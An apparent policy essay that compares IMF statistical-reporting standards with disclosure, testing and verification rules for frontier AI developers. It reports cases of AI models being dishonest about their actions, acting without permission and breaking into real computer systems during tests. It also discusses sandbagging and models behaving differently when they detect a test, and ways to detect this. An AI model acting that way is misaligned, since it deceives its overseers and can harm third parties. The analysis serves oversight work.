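The developer's mean score is 57.5. A competitor whose reports all came 13 days late would score almost the same, though none of its reports would be 40 days late. The regulator should therefore publish each delay as well as the mean. The score also stops falling once a report is 30 days late, so after that it gives the developer no reason to hurry.

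Quast found that the average score across all the countries stayed between 92 and 99%. Late releases earn partial credit, so the share that came out on time may have been below 92%. The countries had chosen to join, and most had mature statistical systems. Quast did not compare them with countries outside the two standards, so the scores show that such deadlines are workable for capable offices, but not how much the rules improved punctuality.

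The index hardly changed between 2006 and 2016. Around 2017 it fell and became more volatile, and its underlying trend slipped from about 96–97% to 94–95%. Emerging economies accounted for most of the lasting decline, though they recovered considerably in 2023. Government finance figures were the most delayed, especially in countries where provinces and municipalities raise much of the tax, perhaps because more offices have to supply numbers.

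Delays also grew during crises. The index dipped mildly during the global financial crisis, dropped sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and fell again around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Before 2017 it recovered quickly from such shocks, but recoveries since then have been slower and less complete. Data tend to arrive later when people need them most, which is the problem the IMF set out to solve after Mexico's crisis.

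Quast suggests tight budgets as one explanation. Spending on general public services, which include statistics, shrank most in 2016 and 2017, just before the index dropped. This is a rough proxy because figures for statistical offices alone are lacking. Foreign aid for statistics in emerging economies also declined substantially between 2013 and 2017. The index doesn't show whether a drop occurs because statistical offices lack staff or because governments dislike the figures.

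Late data may itself be a warning sign. Quast tested whether past changes in a country's index helped identify the quarters when it was in recession. Given one quarter with a recession and one without, the model would rank them correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For banking, currency and government debt crises, the figure was 69%. The overall index added little to recession forecasts that already took past growth into account. Late fiscal data were more useful and improved many crisis forecasts that otherwise relied on private credit growth.

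An AI regulator could similarly treat lengthening delays as a reason to ask questions, though it would need years of dated reports to test whether delays predict problems. Unlike a statistical office, the largest developers could hardly blame late reports on a lack of money. But a serious incident might well occupy the people who write the reports, so a scheme for AI should allow for delays in emergencies and require a public explanation and a new date, as the IMF does. Smaller developers might reasonably get longer deadlines or file fewer reports.

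### Reports that follow launches

AI developers usually publish a model report when they release the model. The report's date therefore depends on the company's commercial plans, and a model that never goes on sale may never get a report.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes two ways the model had become worse. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The public learned this partly because OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the newspaper an interview. A reporting duty that began at launch would have required no disclosure, although test results from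 an unreleased model may reveal a lot about how training goes wrong. A company can also still use a model itself after cancelling its launch.

Parts of a report can also be missing on launch day. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains, OpenAI's framework of May 2026 promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas:

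- hacking;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control, meaning AI systems escaping human control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, all without these ratings. The company says it is confident that it complied with the law. It published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra at the highest risk level for hacking. But according to the Midas Project, that policy does not assess loss of control.

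Whatever a court might decide, the gap was hard to spot because outsiders had to compare a policy document with the reports on three releases. If a regulator had published a table listing each rating and its due date, the missing rating for loss of control would have been obvious on the day it was due.

Launch-day reports leave outsiders uninformed for longest when a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it. Suppose a developer starts using a new model for its own research on 10 January and releases it on 20 June. With a launch-day report, outsiders would learn about the model more than five months after the developer started using it, when it might already have helped to build its successor. With quarterly reports due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they would learn about it by 30 April.

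Charnock and colleagues point out that some internal uses would still not appear in a launch report. A company may use a model to run evaluations or do research unrelated to its next product, so this work has no obvious place in any product's report. Companies also keep training and modifying their internal models, often with no single event comparable to a launch.

Some reporting is no longer tied to model launches. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law, require confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter. Anthropic has written a separate Sabotage Risk Report, for which it gave METR internal documents and answered its questions. METR has also published a report on the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models. These documents cover much of what launch reports miss. But the public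 cannot tell whether a confidential summary is late, or whether a voluntary report is overdue if nobody has announced a due date.

### Dates for quarters instead of models

A calendar of quarterly reports would not give away developers' launch plans. A report due on 30 October would cover every model that the developer used between July and September, so the date would reveal nothing about any of them. Developers could reasonably object to announcing dates for reports on individual models. If a company had to announce in July that it would publish a report on a new model on 14 October, competitors would know roughly when to expect the model and could time their own launches to match.

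The report's contents might still reveal an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues accept that some details could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. They suggest first telling regulators and auditors how internal models relate to public ones, then publishing that information after a short delay. A calendar could accommodate this if it set a separate, fixed date for the delayed part, because a short delay could otherwise easily become permanent.

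A deadline could also push developers to rush their tests. Statistical offices also have to balance speed against accuracy, and often do so by publishing an early figure and revising it later. A developer could report the tests it had finished by the due date and list the others with expected completion dates. Launch-day reports also create pressure to rush, because an unfinished test can delay a product that the rest of the company wants to sell, while a test for a quarterly report need not delay a launch.

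Charnock and colleagues want a report after every significant change as well as every 90 days. Such changes may be frequent, which gives them another reason to worry about rushed or careless reporting. A fixed schedule is also easier to enforce, because reporting after changes relies on the developer to notice and declare them. Charnock and colleagues still want both, because a report after a significant change can be more informative. To limit the work, they point to a suggestion that a report's length should depend on how much the risk has grown. If it has grown little in a quarter, a developer could mostly confirm its previous assessment.

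With fixed quarters, a developer that began using a much stronger model on 1 July would not have to report it until 30 October, 121 days later. A developer could also change its behaviour just before taking its measurements. Charnock and colleagues suggest measuring the average share of internal computing that goes to internal models over the month before publication, but a company that knew the month in advance could move work out of it. An average over the whole quarter would be harder to manipulate.

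The best arrangement would probably combine quarterly reports with two other deadlines. Frontier developers would publish a full report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would also publish a report on each new model no later than the day customers got it, so they would not have to announce the launch in advance. They would send the regulator a short confidential notice within a few days of starting to use a model that was clearly stronger than their previous best. Incidents would need separate deadlines, counted from the event. A developer might be tempted to decide that a new model was not "clearly" stronger, but the regulator could check that decision against the model's test scores in the next quarterly report.

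## Documentation and data quality

A report can cover every category, appear on schedule and still be wrong. IMF staff can see whether a country has published its consumer prices, but not whether its price collectors visited the shops. The SDDS therefore relies on what the IMF calls "monitorable proxies", meaning information that outsiders can check for and use to judge the figures.

### What countries must explain

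SDDS subscribers must publish the methods and sources behind their figures and state where their methods depart from the international manuals. A country whose GDP figures leave out street traders, for instance, should disclose this in its metadata. The country may keep its method, but if it does not describe the departure clearly, the IMF can start the same nonobservance procedure it uses for missing data.

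Subscribers must also publish enough detail for readers to compare related figures. Suppose a government owes 100 billion at the start of the year and borrows a net 8 billion. It should owe about 108 billion at the end, apart from effects such as exchange rate changes. If it reports 120 billion, one of the figures is probably incomplete, and a reader can notice this without seeing the finance ministry's books.

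Countries must also provide information about revisions. The IMF suggests that this could include the size of past revisions and the policy behind them, such as correcting monthly figures once a fuller annual survey is ready. In a comparison with the methods of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, the IMF points out that small revisions may mean either that the early figures were reliable or that nobody updated them with new data.

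Descriptions go out of date, so each SDDS subscriber must certify its metadata within a month of the end of every year. The subscriber either confirms that everything is accurate or sends corrections, and the IMF posts the date of the latest certification. A country that changes its methods between certifications must update the description within the same quarter. In the e-GDDS, the IMF encourages the same kinds of documentation and expects certification every two years.

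Countries certify their own metadata, so the procedure cannot detect deliberate misreporting, but it makes a false description harder to excuse as an oversight. Annual certification would be too infrequent for AI developers, which may change their models and tests several times a year. They could instead certify the descriptions in each quarterly report.

### The Data Quality Assessment Framework

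A country can describe a poor method accurately. To judge the methods themselves, the IMF developed the Data Quality Assessment Framework, which it has used since 2001 in the data module of its Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes. These reports, as the IMF's *Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSCs)* explains, cover 12 areas, including auditing and banking supervision. The framework starts with the prerequisites of quality, such as suitable laws and enough staff, and then covers five dimensions:

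- *Assurances of integrity:* whether statisticians work objectively and free from interference.
- *Methodological soundness:* whether they follow international definitions and classifications.
- *Accuracy and reliability:* whether the source data are good and staff check them for errors.
- *Serviceability:* whether the figures are relevant, timely and consistent with one another.
- *Accessibility:* whether users can find and understand them.

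The IMF's *Data Quality Assessment Framework* divides each dimension into numbered elements, and each element into more specific indicators. One indicator under the prerequisites, for example, is whether staff, computing and money are in proportion to the work. Assessors rate each practice as observed, largely observed, largely not observed or not observed. These ratings compare a country's practices with accepted ones, so even perfect ratings would not show how accurate its GDP figure was.

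An assessment begins when a country invites the IMF. A team of experts spends about two weeks with the country's statisticians and meets users of the figures, such as bankers and rating agencies. The experts consider whether a formal procedure works in practice and whether a country without one achieves the same result in another way. The final report contains their summary, their detailed findings and the authorities' response.

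The IMF's *Review of the Fund's Experience with the Data Module ROSCs* (2003) summarized the first 15 published reports that used the framework, on countries from Sweden to Senegal. Most countries had sound laws, but staff and equipment were often insufficient, and most had trouble obtaining adequate source data. Monetary statistics were the strongest, partly because banks send their data directly to the central bank. Government finance statistics were the weakest, often because they left out operations beyond the central government's budget. Only a few countries routinely studied revisions to their own statistics.

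Some of the problems would not have shown on a data page. In one country, outside influence appeared to hinder updates to the consumer price index weights. In another, the statistics office could not collect data until a minister had set the format and content and the National Assembly had approved them. SDDS subscribers generally received higher ratings, though countries with good statistics are also more likely to subscribe. By June 2003 the IMF had published 23 such reports, and its *Fifth Review of the Fund's Data Standards Initiatives* (2003) reported much the same findings.

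On average, the reports were published nearly seven months after a visit ended, and Costa Rica's took 393 days. Some governments complained that the assessment was only a snapshot. The SDDS now encourages countries to repeat such assessments at least every seven to ten years.

A seven-month review of an AI model might appear after the developer had replaced the model. A review of the developer's testing practices would stay useful for longer. Assessors could ask whether the testers had enough time and computing power, whether they could report bad results without interference from the people planning the launch, and whether they rechecked old results. Such a review would suit an outside body, and the reports on individual models could then be shorter.

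### STREAM, a reporting standard for AI tests

The closest AI counterpart to the IMF's metadata rules is STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score, but does not fully cover trials with human novices or attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

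| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested and the attacker it might help; scores that would show the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded open answers, how, and with how much agreement |
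| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards in place; prompts, tools and computing limits used to bring out the model's full ability |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores, with the people's qualifications, time and resources; or the reason for having none, and another point of comparison |
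| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk; results that would have changed them; expected improvement; time to consider the results before release; disagreements among staff |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones. A reviewer gives one point for each criterion the developer satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The developer gets credit only for information in the model report itself, not for details that readers would have to find in another paper.

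Developers can keep dangerous details out of the report if they give those details to an independent body that publicly vouches for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) suggests how widely to share different kinds of information from biological tests. Developers would publish the main findings and limitations, share full threat models within trusted networks, and disclose a model's specific weaknesses only privately.

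Like the IMF's proxies, STREAM assesses how well a test is described, not how good the test is. A developer could earn full marks for a thorough account of a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

STREAM has a similar rule on stated deviations. Developers must also disclose and explain any change to the method recommended by a test's designer. But each AI test has its own method, so developers have no equivalent of the single manual that national accountants use. A regulator could adopt a common guide, perhaps starting from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers how to design, run and debug automated tests.

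### How three model reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none.

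Individual tests scored lower than this combined result. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion.

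All three developers published their reports before STREAM existed. Scoring also took some judgement, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. The scores are therefore a poor guide to reports published in late 2026, but they show that even the more open companies left out basic information when nobody required it. No one appears to have published a second version of STREAM or an extension to fields such as hacking.

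Others have worked on making test results easier to compare. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared database called EveryEvalEver, with about 230,000 results. If two organisations report different scores for the same model on the same test, readers can see the discrepancy and ask for an explanation, as they can when two sources give different figures for a country's exports. A related format, *Evaluation Cards*, combines details of the test, the model and the results in one record.

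### What changes a test result

The answer format alone can hide progress. OpenAI's o3 report gave both o3 and an earlier model, o1, a score of 59% on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picked one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, a non-profit that designs biological tests, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed and colleagues.

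A model's score also depends on its prompts and tools. A model with web search, a calculator and instructions to work step by step may solve problems that it fails without them. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 research by Davidson and others, which found that such additions can raise a model's score to that of a much larger one. Safeguards can lower the score. If a model refuses half the questions, its score is a poor measure of what it could do for someone who had bypassed the refusals.

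The number of attempts can change the result even more. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The relevant figure depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker can see at once whether a program has broken into a network, so the 67% is more relevant. A novice with five laboratory protocols may not know which one works, in which case the 20% is more relevant.

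Scores can also be too high if the model has memorised questions and answers that were in its training data. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on them with its results on the others. A much lower score on the private tasks suggests memorisation. SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters that make copies of a test easy to find in training data.

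Graders introduce errors of their own. A strict answer key may reject a correct answer because it is in different units. Automated graders, which are AI models themselves, can give higher marks to answers from models of the same family. STREAM therefore calls for developers to say whether they compared an automated grader with human experts and how often the two agreed.

A score also needs a point of comparison. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models, which made the new model look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test was unfair to them. Human scores can also be too low if the participants have little time or no reason to try hard,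 which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

Apart from memorisation and lenient grading, most of these problems make a model look weaker than it is. A high score on a well-protected test is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. Yet when an ability is dangerous, developers use low scores to justify a release.

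### The margin of error

Even a well-run test has a margin of error, because a different set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. For a model that passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 65 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 56% to 74%. If a regulator had set the danger threshold at 70%, the developer could truthfully report a score below it, but the test would not have shown that the true success rate was below 70%.

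With 100 tasks, the model would have to pass no more than 60 for the top of the interval to stay below 70%. Alternatively, the developer could use a larger test, because a score of 65% on about 350 tasks would bring the top of the interval down to 70%. The Claude Opus 4 report included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with only 33 questions. On a test of that length, a score of 65% would have an interval from about 49% to 81%.

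A regulator should therefore require the top of the interval, not just the score, to be below the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to run larger tests. If only the score counted, they could run a small test and hope for a lucky result.

The formula assumes the tasks are independent. Ten questions about the same experiment give less information than ten about different experiments, so the true interval may be wider. Rerunning the same 100 tasks reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but not the effect of which tasks were chosen. The interval also does not account for poor prompts or active safeguards, which could make the whole range too low.

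The IMF encourages e-GDDS participants to describe the sampling errors in their surveys, and STREAM asks developers for an interval and the number of runs. All three reports that Reed and colleagues studied included a form of the virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it.

### Models that alter their own results

Most of these problems have counterparts in official statistics, where surveys also have sampling errors and badly worded questions. But unlike the price of bread, which is the same whether or not a statistician records it, an AI model's performance can depend on what the task appears to be for. A model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, or it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

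An AI model that underperforms on capability tests resembles Volkswagen's diesel cars more closely than anything in the IMF's experience. The cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests lasted. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model may learn during training to underperform on tests without anyone at the company intending it. The developer could then describe its test honestly and in full and still publish a misleading score.

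Comparing scores might reveal that a model is holding back when a single score would not. A developer could give a model two matched sets of coding tasks, presenting one as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. If the model completed 10% of the tasks in the safety set and 16% in the other, the stated purpose might be affecting how hard it tried. The gap would not prove that the model was holding back on purpose, since one set of instructions might be clearer than the other.

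Developers could include this kind of comparison in their reports and publish both scores, but it would need many tasks. With 100 independent items in each version, the difference between scores of 10% and 16% would be within the margin of error. Distinguishing that difference from chance would take about 240 items in each version. The comparison would also not detect a model that underperformed equally in both versions.

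The regulator could also compare a model's score in a dangerous field with its scores in related ones. If a model did very well in general biology but poorly on questions about pathogens, the regulator could ask the developer why. The developer might have deliberately removed dangerous knowledge from the model, as some companies do, and it could support that explanation by describing what it had removed and how hard testers had tried to recover it. But the developer could certify only how it had tested the model, not that the score was the best the model could do.

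## Who measures and who verifies

Someone has to produce each disclosed figure, publish it, check that it was published, and check that it is accurate. The IMF data standards divide these jobs among several bodies but leave most of the accuracy checking undone.

| Job | IMF data standards | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the figure | Statistical office, central bank or finance ministry | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
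| Publish it | The same agencies, through a national data page | The developer, usually in a model report |
| Check that it appeared | IMF software and staff | Mostly watchdogs and journalists |
| Check that it is true | Invited assessors, and Eurostat for members of the European Union | Outside evaluators, with the access the developer allows |

The statistical office usually compiles prices and GDP, the central bank compiles reserves, and the finance ministry supplies the government's own accounts. SDDS subscribers must publish the terms under which their agencies produce statistics, which helps readers judge how independent the statisticians are of ministers. A finance ministry that reports a deficit is reporting on its own work, unlike a statistical office that reports rising prices.

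IMF software records when each new figure is released and which period it covers, so a country cannot pass off last month's number as new. The country remains responsible for accuracy, and the IMF assesses data quality only occasionally, mostly by invitation. A subscriber may also ask another subscriber or an outside agency to review its statistics.

IMF economists who study a country may notice bad data but have reasons to keep quiet. *Old Acquaintances* (de Las Casas and Pedraglio, 2016), a review for the IMF's evaluation office, describes some of them. A 2007 evaluation found that staff routinely certified countries' data as adequate for the IMF's monitoring, whether or not the data were adequate. Staff wanted smooth relations with national authorities, and management had not backed them when they pressed for better data. A later evaluation found that staff felt uncomfortable challenging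 rich countries, which they assumed understood their own banks better, but raised the alarm about emerging markets despite the same gaps in data.

Even when governments share confidential data on individual banks, IMF teams generally cannot assess its accuracy. An outside reviewer of an AI company may have the same difficulty, since the reviewer depends on the company's goodwill and knows less about its systems than the company's staff do.

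### Other ways to catch false data

Many false figures are discovered because someone else has records of the same thing. If one country reports exporting goods worth $10 billion to another, the importing country should report about that much, plus several per cent for freight and insurance. If the importing country reports $13 billion, exporters may be understating their sales to avoid tax, or one of the two customs services may be miscounting.

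Accounting identities help check data within a single country, because a government that spends more than it collects must borrow or sell something. A deficit that officials leave out of the budget therefore tends to show up later in the debt. Private estimates can also expose false data, as they did when Argentina understated its inflation. Economists compare reported growth with the brightness of a country's lights in nighttime satellite images.

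None of these checks proves who is lying, and in most of them a small gap can have an innocent explanation. They also take time. Greece's debt grew for years by more than its reported deficits could explain before anyone established the true size of those deficits.

### The Greek deficits

Greece subscribed to the SDDS in November 2002. In March 2004 it told the EU statistical office Eurostat that its government deficit for 2003 had been 1.7% of GDP, below the EU's limit of 3%. The new government elected that month opened an audit of the public accounts, while Eurostat pressed for answers about the figures. By May the reported deficit for 2003 had risen to 3.2%, and by September to 4.6%.

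Greece and Eurostat then went back through the earlier years.

| Year | Deficit before the revision, % of GDP | Deficit after the 2004 revision, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The 1999 figure mattered most, because EU governments had relied on it when they admitted Greece to the euro. The old accounts left out much of the spending on military equipment and some of the interest on government debt, and overstated the surplus of the social security funds. Former ministers objected that their successors had moved military costs into earlier years to make the previous government look bad. The accounting for those costs was debatable, but it explained only part of the gap.

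The European Commission then asked for Eurostat to be given the power to inspect government accounts. The member governments did not want Eurostat auditing them, and in 2005 they agreed only to visits about statistical methods.

In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008 and forecast 3.7% for 2009. It sent Eurostat new figures on 2 October, two days before an election. On 21 October, after the opposition won, it sent different figures, with a deficit of 7.7% for 2008 and 12.5% for 2009. Eurostat refused to validate them. In January 2010 the Commission reported that Greece had poor accounting methods and had also deliberately misreported figures.

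The estimate for 2009 rose to 13.6% in April 2010 and 15.4% that November. The original 3.7% was a forecast, so a deep recession accounts for some of the difference. But officials had also left out unpaid hospital bills and the losses of some state-owned companies. Currency swaps dating from 2001 had hidden part of the debt, much as Thailand's forward contracts had hidden its loss of reserves. Investors stopped trusting Greek figures, Greece's borrowing costs rose sharply, and in May 2010 it needed a rescue loan from other euro countries and the IMF.

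Greece subscribed to the SDDS throughout, but neither error came to light through the standard. Both times, a new government that could blame its predecessor disclosed the error, and Eurostat's questions and visits helped establish its size. In 2009 the Bank of Greece, which tracked the government's cash payments separately, also had figures that pointed to a much larger deficit than the official forecast. Eurostat did better than the IMF because it had the right to question the figures and could publicly reject them. Even so, it had accepted the 5.0% deficit figure for 2008 six months before Greece revised it.

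EU governments finally gave Eurostat wider powers in 2010. Greece also took its statistical office out of the finance ministry and made it independent. The office's new head, the former IMF economist Andreas Georgiou, produced the 15.4% deficit figure, and Eurostat accepted it. Greek prosecutors charged him with inflating the deficit. The courts eventually cleared him of that charge, but in 2017 a court convicted him of sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval.

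### What outsiders can check about AI

AI has no equivalent of an independent statistical office. A developer's testers work for the executives who decide when to launch the model, so its disclosures are more like a finance ministry's report on its own deficit. Nor can its test results be checked against a counterpart's records, as a country's trade figures can be checked against those of its trading partners.

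Computing power is a partial exception, because chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers keep their own records. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could supply 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If its report accounts for only 150 million, the regulator can ask what happened to the other 66 million. Repairs and idle time would explain some of the gap, but an undisclosed training run might explain the rest.

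For most other claims, what outsiders can check depends on whether the model is public.

| Developer's claim | Check with ordinary public access | What a fuller check needs |
|---|---|---|
| A released model scores 65% on a published test | Possible if the developer states the version, prompts and tools | Lasting access to the same version |
| A released model gives little help with biological weapons | Weak, because safeguards may hide the ability | A version without refusals, and specialists |
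| Its safeguards resist attack | Partial, through attempts to defeat them | Details of the filters and the monitoring |
| An unreleased model is no stronger than the public one | None | The unreleased model |
| A training run used fewer than 10^26 operations | None | Computing logs |
| An expert reviews 90% of changes to training | None | Internal records and interviews |
| Four serious incidents occurred last quarter | Only if others noticed them | Usage logs and interviews |

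The claims that outsiders can test are therefore mostly about products on sale, and even for these the results can be misleading. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how often a customer may query a model can prevent testers from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful. Companies also replace old versions, so testers cannot repeat a test later.

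Looking only at released models can also distort the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Scores for its internal models make a lasting acceleration much more plausible.

### The outside evaluators

METR and Apollo Research are two of the four organisations that have done much of the outside testing of frontier models. METR, a Californian non-profit, tests how well models work autonomously and reviews companies' claims about risk. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for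 deception, has relied on both grants and commercial work for funding.

The other two are government bodies funded by taxpayers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. Both have tested models mainly under voluntary agreements, and the US executive order of June 2026 also called for a voluntary scheme.

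Government testers can work with versions of a model that the public never gets. The UK institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was its usual practice at the time, but it published what it had seen even though this reflected badly on it. That willingness is a point in favour of government testing, although the test did harm.

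Charnock and colleagues separate three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into levels and match these to the vague standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send questions and read answers | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
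| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal signals | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including retraining | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Grey-box access can include the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. When the model gets a question wrong, the tester can then see whether the right answer had a 1% or a 45% chance, and needs fewer runs to measure an ability than with answers alone. White-box access lets testers train the model further, which may bring out an ability that it had held back in ordinary tests.

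The time evaluators get with a model varies as much as their access to it. Some get more than 20 working days, but Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to find a fault in one, fix it and start again.

Access to a model and information about it need not increase together, although the levels are defined as if they do. In its deepest review of Anthropic, METR received a great deal of internal information but no access to the unreleased models. A regulator should therefore set separate requirements for access, information and time.

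### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research (METR, 2026). METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

A relatively light review followed in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. The three METR researchers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, but did neither.

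Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they rejected much of its case for that conclusion. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They considered the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made the company's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

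METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and staff numbers, as well as scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR could therefore question how Anthropic interpreted its data, but could not rerun the tests behind the scores.

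Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

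Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking how METR reached its overall judgement. The redacted material included an analysis of what might slow further progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive.

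The most useful finding for a disclosure rule came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

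METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low. But it found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. "Not yet a factor of two" may have been literally true, but readers could not have told from it how close the company was. Outsiders could learn of the difference only from someone who had read both versions.

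Preparing for a review can also uncover mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

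### Who should do the checking

A compulsory scheme could rely on self-certification, accredited auditors or government testing.

The IMF relies on self-certification, which costs little. At an AI developer, an executive would sign each quarterly report, and a law could punish knowingly false signatures, a power the IMF lacks. Self-certification would work best for matters such as computing power, where other people have records that might contradict the developer, and worst for unreleased models, where the signature might be the only evidence.

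Accredited auditors would be private bodies approved by a regulator, like the accountants who check company accounts. They would need common rules. Charnock and colleagues cite one possible starting point, AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Government testing would instead make officials responsible for some or all of the checks. Both arrangements raise questions about independence, staffing and secrecy.

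#### Conflicts of interest

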